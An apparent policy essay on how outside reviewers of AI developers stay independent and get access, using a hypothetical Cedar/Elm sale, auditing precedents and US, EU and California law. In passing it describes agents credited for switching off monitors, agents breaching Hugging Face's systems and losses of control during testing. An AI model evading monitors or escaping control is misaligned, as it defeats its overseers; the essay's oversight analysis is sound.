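Cedar, an invented developer, gives three reviewers 120 days to find out whether its latest training run rewarded agents for avoiding its monitors. The run began 50 days before the review and ends on the review's tenth day. Cedar's systems delete monitoring logs after 60 days.

On day 35 the board removes the chief executive, who had opposed selling the company. On day 42 it signs a contract to sell the models and code to a competitor called Elm and transfer most of the staff there, and the sale closes on day 80.

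Suppose first that the agreement has none of the six clauses. On day 36 the interim chief executive pauses the review until the company has "completed its transition". Five of the twelve employees on the approved list resign. Nobody turns off automatic log deletion, so the last logs from the training run are deleted on day 70. On day 80 the models go to Elm, but the contract stays with Cedar, which is left with some cash and an office lease. Elm's lawyers tell the reviewers that Elm has no agreement with them.

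The reviewers have had 35 of their 120 days. They noticed that alerts fell by half in the run's last week, which could mean that agents had learned to avoid the monitors or had just changed tasks. They can't find out which. They also can't publish the question, because their contract lets them publish only after Cedar has reviewed a final report. When the contract expires on day 120, the public doesn't know that the review stopped.

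With the clauses, Cedar suspends deletion on the day it signs. The oldest logs from the run are then 50 days old, so all of them survive. The board tells the reviewers about the dismissal on day 36. The interim chief executive may still pause the work for up to ten days, but the contract extends the review by the length of the pause. From day 46 the reviewers interview four of the five employees who are leaving. One tells them that an engineer changed the reward rules a week before the run ended, and the training records confirm it.

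Elm signs the agreement before the sale closes, because Cedar can't otherwise transfer the models. Moving the systems interrupts access for 12 days, so the end of the review shifts to day 142. On day 95, Elm announces that its own safety team will finish the work and tells the reviewers to leave. The neutral person finds that this is not a listed cause for ending their access.

Elm may then decide that 47 more days of review would harm it less than a public dispute. If so, the reviewers finish on day 142 and report that the new reward rules had given agents credit for completing tasks even when the agents switched off a monitor.

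If Elm locks the reviewers out instead, they publish an exit statement. It says that they had access for 73 of their 120 days, that they had confirmed a change to the reward rules but not yet its effect, and that Elm's reason for ending their access is one the contract does not allow. Elm publishes a reply. The evaluator that Elm hires in the autumn reads both, asks for the handover file, and checks the logs against the checksums in the index. But if Elm hires nobody, the logs stay closed to outsiders unless the reviewers go to court.

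## What keeps a reviewer independent of the developer?

Elm could also avoid a dispute by hiring an evaluator that has reasons to go easy on it. It could do this without bribing anyone, because a developer makes several ordinary decisions about its reviewers that each give them some reason to please it.

The developer usually chooses the reviewer, which worries experts cited in NDTV's report on Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators use different methods, so a developer can get a milder report, even from an honest group, by picking one that tends to find less. The developer often pays the fee too, and a small organisation can hardly afford to lose a client that provides half its income. A developer that approves the team's members, as OpenAI does in many cases, can keep out the person who asks the hardest questions.

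If a developer buys other services from the reviewer's firm, the firm has more to lose than the review fee. The developer may also hire the reviewer's staff, and an evaluator who hopes for a job there won't want to embarrass her future colleagues. The developer decides whether to invite the reviewer back, which matters even to unpaid reviewers, as METR acknowledged about its Hugging Face report.

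### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much such arrangements matter comes from factories. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires its more polluting plants to have an auditor measure their emissions every year. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in the study to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

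The experimenters randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group, so these plants could no longer choose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee, paid from a central pool and high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the readings, so auditors knew they might be caught if they invented a number. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

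Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' checks found that 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old arrangement, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused most of the false reports.

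The experiment is strong evidence that auditors shade their findings in a company's favor when that company picks and pays them. It is weaker evidence about which remedy to copy, because the plants got all the changes together. If the repeated measurements caused most of the improvement, a pooled fund without them would help less than the experiment suggests.

An AI evaluator's work is also harder to check than a pollution auditor's. An engineer can put a second probe into the same chimney, but nobody can directly measure whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. A second evaluator could still repeat some of the work, for instance by rerunning a sample of tests on a saved checkpoint. Gujarat's regulator also received the audit reports and could punish plants that exceeded the limit, so accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up. Gujarat had enough certified auditors to assign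 them by lot, but only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR.

### Enron's auditor and the law that followed

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for other services. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client. One of them noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron.

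Enron also influenced who at Andersen could question its accounts. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to several of Enron's methods. Enron's executives complained, and Andersen took him off the work. An AI developer that approves each member of a review team could keep a critic off the team without having to complain. An agreement can reduce that danger by letting the developer reject a person only for a stated security reason, which goes into the log of refused requests.

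Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars the auditor of a listed company from selling that company certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, legal services and the design of financial computer systems. The auditor can still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it beforehand. That committee, made up of independent directors, now hires, pays and oversees the auditor in place of management. The partner in charge must hand the audit over to another partner after five years. An audit firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

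The act left listed companies choosing and paying their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But moving the choice from managers to independent directors would cost an AI developer almost nothing. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety and Security Committee could select the assessors and approve their contracts instead of the executives who run the training.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

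No equivalent law covers AI evaluators. On 18 September Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership, in which Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which raises the problem of independence. Anthropic cited the urgency of the work and said that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

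The larger conflict comes from Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Claude, and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. If Faculty published a damning report on Claude, Accenture's consultants would have to keep selling Claude to clients who had read the report. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed the conflict.

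On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed the evaluators' public letter. The signatories wrote that embedded evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies, answer to them, accept payment that depends on the findings, or have other significant business with the company under review. A fixed fee from Anthropic would meet these conditions, but a joint business group with 30,000 trained consultants would violate the last one on any ordinary reading of "significant".

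*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) attributes the letter to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organisations include possible competitors for Accenture's contract. The letter's backers therefore have their own interest in who gets this work, which is a reason to examine their conditions carefully. But the ban on other business closely resembles the rule Congress adopted after Enron.

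Accenture's size also gives it some protection against pressure from Anthropic, but individual employees can still have personal reasons to keep a client. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small nonprofit dependent on one developer's fees might not. It announced a similar deal with OpenAI days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the partner who led the Enron audit still had strong personal reasons to keep the client. The independence of Faculty's evaluators therefore depends on who decides their pay and promotion,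 and whether those people also answer for sales of Claude.

Choosing an accounting firm instead might not make the reviewer more independent. Fortune (2026) reported that KPMG, one of the four largest, made its own deal with Anthropic in May.

### METR and its donors

Tom's Guide reports that METR, which refuses money from AI companies, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

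METR relies on donations instead. According to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR was due in 2024 to receive about $17 million of a $38 million grant arranged by the Audacious Project, a funding initiative. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but few donors could match Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture, which averages at least $200 million a year.

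METR has also become stricter about donors. Barnes, its founder, once described a policy that allowed some donations from AI companies' staff, though not from senior decision-makers, and kept them below half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But the companies give METR free computing, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

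Critics say that money from AI companies' investors can reach METR indirectly. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, and Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claims that this wealth helps to fund METR through affiliated charities. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim, but cites a Forbes estimate that the holding is at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

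If Bass is right, a bad review that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% could cost the nonprofit about $70 million, roughly what METR raised in six months. Neither Moskovitz nor the charities Bass mentions appear on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit. The allegation is about a donor's possible motive, and nobody has shown that a donor changed a finding.

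Bak-Coleman's criticism is broader and harder to answer. He traces money from investors in AI companies through charities to evaluators, with staff moving among all of them. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has paid much attention to AI risk. He gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Dattani is therefore a personal link between two of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about similar arrangements if the companies were BP and Shell.

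One test, from METR's own conflict policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every tie would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many people probably would trust it less, at least if the report was favourable. METR's published work gives some reason for trust, since METR found weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. But outsiders can't see the findings it decided not to pursue.

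Personal ties seem more likely than a donor's investments to affect a report, because people find it hard to write harshly about friends and former colleagues, even when nobody is paying them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI companies' staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that Joe Benton recently joined METR from Anthropic.

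Donations keep the developer from controlling the income of a reviewer such as METR, but donors could also influence its findings. Those who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming results rather than reassuring ones, and a reviewer that wants another grant could come to emphasise them.

### The proposed remedies

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They also want accreditation, regular rotation of assessors, and a protected channel for reporting interference.

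| Remedy | What changes | What the developer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers pay the fund, and the fund pays the reviewer | Whether it goes on contributing, and how much access it gives |
| Assignment by a third party | Someone else picks the reviewer, by lot or by skill | Access, job offers and other contracts |
| Accreditation | Only reviewers who meet a standard qualify | Which accredited reviewer it picks and pays |
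| Cooling-off period | Staff wait before they move between reviewer and developer | Choice, payment and future invitations |
| Disclosure of ties | Readers learn who paid whom and who worked where | Everything, though in public |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but the Forum's members are the companies under review. If contributions stay voluntary, the companies may give less the year after the fund sends in demanding reviewers. Developers could reduce this risk by committing money for five years at a time and letting people with no ties to any developer choose the assessors. Donors could also contribute, but they would then have influence over every reviewer instead of one.

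A third party could assign reviewers only if there were enough qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that expert reviewers and the people they review will probably have crossed paths during their careers. An August 2026 article in Fortune is more hopeful, arguing that evaluators, cybersecurity firms and big audit firms already have much of the expertise but lack a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. Both may be right, since the firms exist but a rule against other business with the developer could exclude several of the largest.

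Commercial ties can leave few independent reviewers to choose from. Suppose twelve organisations could examine a training run, but five sell services to the developer and four are embedded at its rivals under terms that forbid other work. A lottery to choose the reviewer would then have only three candidates, and the developer might fairly object to one of them on security grounds. The Straits Times reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, suggests that academics, government agencies and civil society could do some of the work. They would widen the pool, though many would need training in how to handle a developer's secrets.

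Accreditation could show which reviewers are competent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. These levels would help readers tell a five-day test from a four-month review. But credentials don't guarantee independence, as the certified auditors in Gujarat and the licensed firm Andersen showed. Accreditation also favours whoever writes the standard, and a costly process could exclude small groups. Fathom has pushed for laws on "independent verification organizations".

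A cooling-off period might bar evaluators from taking a job at a developer for a year after reviewing it, and bar former employees from reviewing their old company for a year after leaving. The main objection is that this could make qualified reviewers scarcer, because AI companies can pay far more than nonprofits, and researchers who can't return to industry may never leave it. A narrower rule would let an evaluator such as METR hire someone from Anthropic immediately but keep that person off reviews of Anthropic for a year.

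Share ownership needs a separate rule, because waiting a year after leaving a company would not make an evaluator independent if she still owned its shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares until some time after they leave. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. An evaluator who still owns shares should probably not review the company's rivals either, because a harsh report on OpenAI, for example, could raise the value of Anthropic shares.

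Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to adopt now. Under AEF-1, evaluators already answer questions about conflicts of interest. The disclosure should cover fees, free computing, other contracts, shares and recent jobs, and should name donors who provide, say, more than 5% of the reviewer's income. But if a report's author once worked for the developer, readers can't easily tell how much less to trust the report. Disclosure also may not improve the review itself. Enron disclosed the fees of its auditor, Andersen, to shareholders months before it collapsed, but this didn't make the audit any better.

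An access agreement can settle in advance whether reviewers will be invited back. If the developer commits at the start to three reviews by the same team, at a fee it can't reduce, the team can publish a harsh first report without losing the second review. Another team should take over after the third, because a long working relationship also creates ties between reviewers and the developer.

### When a sale creates the conflict

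Koivula and Tlaie's fund would not protect a reviewer from a company that wanted to buy it, as OpenAI reportedly wanted to buy Goodfire. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating its own safety incidents, and that Altman took part in the discussions. The suggested price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

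If Goodfire had accepted, the people who began assessing OpenAI's training runs in November would have been OpenAI employees. They could have done the same technical work, but outsiders would have had no more reason to trust it than any other internal test. Even now, Goodfire wants developers as customers, which gives it a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire as part of a $50 million funding round in 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), and ITHome puts its share at $1 million. A stake of that size gives Anthropic little power over Goodfire, but it means that a competitor of OpenAI owns part of OpenAI's assessor. The evaluators' letter rules out ownership by AI companies, but the passage quoted in The Straits Times does not specify how small a stake is harmless, so an access agreement should give a figure for the largest stake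 allowed.

OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose software developers use to compare large language models, including Anthropic's and Google's, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* adds that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 use it. OpenAI therefore owns a tool that compares its own models with its competitors'. It plans to keep supporting Promptfoo's open-source tools, and outsiders can inspect their code to see whether a new version treats OpenAI's models more leniently, though they couldn't inspect a human reviewer's judgement in that way.

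A reviewer can also lose its independence when someone buys the developer. Suppose the three reviewers at Cedar work for a firm that has no ties to Cedar but earns 30% of its income from consulting for Elm. Their review is independent until day 80, when Elm takes over Cedar's models. From then on, they are reviewing their firm's largest client, even though the firm has changed nothing.

Under American rules for financial auditors, an auditor may get up to six months after a client's merger to end a conflict that the merger created. That would be too long for a 120-day review, which would finish before the deadline. The reviewers at Cedar learn of the sale on day 42, so their firm has 38 days, until day 80, to choose between the consulting contract and the review. If it keeps the contract, the reviewers should hand their file to a team without ties to Elm before day 80 and mark which findings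 they had reached before they heard of the sale.

If Elm owned 20% of the firm, the problem would be harder to solve, because the firm can cancel a contract but can't make an investor sell. The access agreement should therefore require the firm to hand over to a second reviewer in that case, and should name that reviewer at the start, before anyone knows who the buyer will be.

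## What happens when a developer refuses access?

Naming a second reviewer in advance helps only if the developer gives at least one of the reviewers access. The developer can refuse outright, as Elm did when it told Cedar's reviewers to leave. It can also refuse without saying so, by answering late, handing over only part of a record, or deciding that a request falls outside the agreed scope.

### What the reviewer can do alone

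The reviewer should first enter the refusal in the log of refused requests. She then has to decide how much the missing record weakens her conclusions. Financial auditors have two standard ways to report such a gap. If a client withholds evidence about one part of its accounts, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

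Apollo could treat its four claims about OpenAI's models in the same way. Without the training data, it couldn't judge whether training had given the models an incentive to subvert, but it could still report whether its own tests had elicited subversion. If OpenAI also withheld the monitoring data and the records of internal use, Apollo would have good evidence on only one of the four claims. It should then say that it has no opinion on the overall risk.

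The SEC does not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor declines to give an opinion on them. An AI developer can release its model on the same day that an outside reviewer declines to give a conclusion because the developer refused access. The developer's system card might call the evaluation "inconclusive", which readers could take to mean that the tests were difficult rather than that the developer withheld records. The reviewer therefore needs to publish her own statement of which record she asked for, who refused it and which conclusion it would have settled.

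The auditor can also withdraw. This keeps the developer from citing a review based on too little evidence, but it ends her remaining access, and the developer can replace her with someone who asks for less. Withdrawal makes sense when even a heavily qualified report would mislead people. She can make the threat more credible by saying at the start when she would leave, for instance if she hasn't seen the monitoring logs by day 30.

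A public complaint during the review may achieve more. After Alex Meinke of Apollo complained about OpenAI in December, Mark Chen replied that Apollo could ask for more access. Outsiders can now hold OpenAI to that reply. But an evaluator that complains may not get to test the next model. Kokotajlo told NPR that the terms evaluators accept are "just about how much dignity they have". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

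### Suing for breach of contract

If the contract promised the records, the reviewer can sue. American courts normally award the money the injured party lost, and an unpaid reviewer has lost very little. Suppose a nonprofit's six evaluators spend 20 working days waiting for files, at a cost of $1,000 each per day. The nonprofit could claim perhaps $120,000, a small sum for a large developer. The public loses more from the refusal than the nonprofit does, but it is not a party to the contract.

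The agreement can require the developer to pay a fixed sum for each day it refuses access. California courts generally uphold such a clause unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties signed. The payments should go to an unrelated charity, because an auditor that received them would have a financial interest in finding refusals.

A court can also order the developer to open its files. Judges do this when money can't make up for the breach, and an auditor has a strong argument that it can't. But judges are reluctant to supervise a working relationship for months, and they can't enforce a promise whose meaning is unclear. A judge could order a developer to open the monitoring logs of a named training run by a set date, but would struggle to enforce a promise of "relevant" data, the word used in Apollo's agreement, and couldn't order engineers to be frank.

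Lawsuits are also slow. Musk had far more money than any evaluator, yet almost a year passed between his federal complaint and the order that made OpenAI hand over documents about Altman's dismissal. A reviewer can ask for an urgent temporary order, but she must show that she will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. A four-month review could end before a judge ruled even on that request.

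In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers. A contract can make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, but California law applies such a clause to both sides, even if the contract mentions only one. A small nonprofit that lost could owe the developer's legal fees and might have to close.

Even a reviewer who wins a lawsuit may not be able to tell the public much. She could demand records as evidence during the suit, but the judge would probably order her to keep trade secrets confidential, perhaps on stricter terms than the contract's. Most small reviewers would do better with a clause that makes the neutral person's decisions binding and lets a court enforce them. The court would then only have to decide whether the developer had obeyed a specific ruling.

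### California and New York

California's SB 53 does not require developers to give outside reviewers access. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that refuses all outside access can probably comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved.

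Reviewers can still use the law, because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promises evaluators access to training records, a refusal may break the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. So a reviewer who negotiates a contract should ask the developer to put the main promise in its framework as well. The developer can remove the promise later, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

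In September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws on AI auditors, and neither gives auditors a right of access. SB 813 requires a state agency to prepare, by January 2028, the rules for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one, and the sponsor's announcement, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary.

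SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to cooperate. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A developer that refused every audit would have no such evidence to offer. The law also lets verifiers charge market rates, but it provides no money for computing. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face inquiry, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. A developer could therefore open every file to a verifier and still hamper its work by refusing to supply the computing power needed to read them.

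The other law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 before they audit the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), their reports must describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, which already knows what it withheld, so a contract should let the auditor publish the description of those gaps.

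Under AB 1405, an auditor that conceals a developer's refusal could lose its registration, but the developer doesn't violate the law by refusing. The law probably also doesn't cover work like Apollo's, because testing whether a model schemes isn't checking compliance with state law.

AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. This could help later reviewers, because an audit's evidence could outlast several changes of owner. Developers that insist on keeping every note on their own machines will have to change their contracts, at least for audits the law covers.

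New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

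### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it complies with the act, known as SB 315.

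Under the Illinois act, the developer has to give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor therefore has a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, which METR and Apollo currently lack. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings.

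The right has limits. The auditor examines compliance with the act, which depends heavily on a framework the developer wrote. If that framework is vague, she has little to check. The phrase "reasonably necessary" is open to the same dispute as "relevant" was at OpenAI. The auditor must also follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026), which a developer could write to slow her work.

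Carahsoft, a technology supplier, summarises the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so an auditor who can't get a file has to persuade him to do so. If a court treated 20 refused requests as 20 violations, the maximum would be $58 million. If it treated them as one failure to cooperate, the maximum would be $1 million, which a developer with a damaging record might be willing to pay to keep it closed.

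The attorney general may not easily learn that a developer refused access. The developer sends him a redacted report and publishes it within 30 days, but DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. He would have to use his general investigative powers. An auditor can help by listing refusals in a separate section with no confidential detail, so the developer has little excuse to redact it.

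Illinois will also receive some information directly from developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes summaries, normally sent every three months, of the catastrophic risks that a developer sees in its internal use of models. If a summary mentions a risk that the auditor hasn't heard about, she knows what to ask for. Developers must also keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a new board or buyer should be able to read reports written before it took over.

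### The European Commission's powers

The European Union can already punish a refusal directly under its AI Act. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. If these don't settle whether a company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can also evaluate models to investigate Europe-wide risks.

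Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses or supplies misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. Illinois would have to prove about 200 violations to reach that sum.

But only the Commission can decide to use these powers. An evaluator who is refused access can tell the Commission what she knows, but can't make it act. Any experts the Commission appoints work for it, and it decides what to publish. The act also applies mainly to models on the European market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions. A developer could argue that the Commission has no right to its records of such models, at least until the developer sells them in Europe.

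A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the act. Meta declined to sign it. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models and to give them adequate access. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A signatory that breaks the code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses a simple way of showing that it complies and will probably get closer attention from the Commission.

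### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give reviewers stronger rights than any American law in force. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes two kinds of outside review. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier.

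The verifier would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". It would judge whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk enough, a broader question than whether the developer keeps its promises. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so refusing one file for a month could cost $30 million. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could enforce the rules.

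Licensing would give verifiers their own reason to insist on access. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer failed to act. A verifier that let a developer withhold the log that would have revealed the danger would therefore risk losing its licence and its business.

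A refusal would make the bill's strongest sanction harder to use. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model. But a verifier that can't see the records may be unable to show that a risk is imminent. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close. The power to order a developer to open a file within days would be a useful addition.

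The bill could also take away the rights that reviewers are about to gain. It would stop states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing of catastrophic risk, and the sponsors' summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If Congress passed the bill with weaker access provisions, Illinois's audits might never begin.

OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the package containing the bill could be ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He called the process "frustratingly slow".

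The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 apply to any company that meets their definitions, so a new owner can't escape them by declining to take over a contract. The FRONTIER Act covers a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and SB 53 uses similar wording. An investment firm that bought finished models and trained nothing might therefore fall outside both laws until it substantially modified the models. Moving the models to a small subsidiary would be a less effective way to avoid the laws, because both count the revenue of affiliated companies.

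### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026) reports that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

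No court can enforce the accord as it stands. Congress did not pass it, so it creates no offence and no penalty. It isn't a contract with an evaluator, because no evaluator signed it and the companies made no specific promise to any of them. A company that turned METR away could say it kept its promise by giving another firm access. It could probably also say that a five-day test was enough, since the quoted promise doesn't specify which records the auditor sees or for how long.

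An access agreement can require the developer to report every refused request to a board committee within a week. This may be more useful than the promise of an auditor, because directors who receive these reports can overrule the managers and can't later claim they weren't told.

Public promises can also have unintended legal effects. California and federal consumer law prohibit companies from deceiving the public. If a signatory advertised its independent audits while refusing to let the auditors see anything important, an attorney general could argue that the advertisement was false. That argument needs a specific promise, and the accord contains few. OpenAI's statement that its assessors get "deep access" is more specific, and Altman's promise of employee-like access is more specific still.

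### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims. The first alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer law, by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large.

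The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works. It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, and counting ChatGPT's users that way would make the total vastly larger. Either way, the court-ordered changes probably matter more for safety.

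Neither claim is for breach of the agreement that Bonta negotiated before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, calls the agreement binding and mentions an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. To prove a breach, the state would need to know what the committee saw and decided. Under consumer law, the state can start from public statements and known incidents, which may be one reason it chose that law.

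California's investigation of OpenAI before the lawsuit shows how much a public authority can learn from a reluctant company. The complaint counts more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing, a figure that came from OpenAI itself. But Attorney General Bonta had also served a subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and in October according to IBTimes UK. His office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its "detailed questions". If a company disputes a subpoena, the state has to ask a judge to enforce it. When even a state with its own lawyers can face such delays, a nonprofit with a contract has little chance of forcing a quick answer.

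Now that the case is in court, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. It has also made the missing answers part of its case, alleging in the complaint that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

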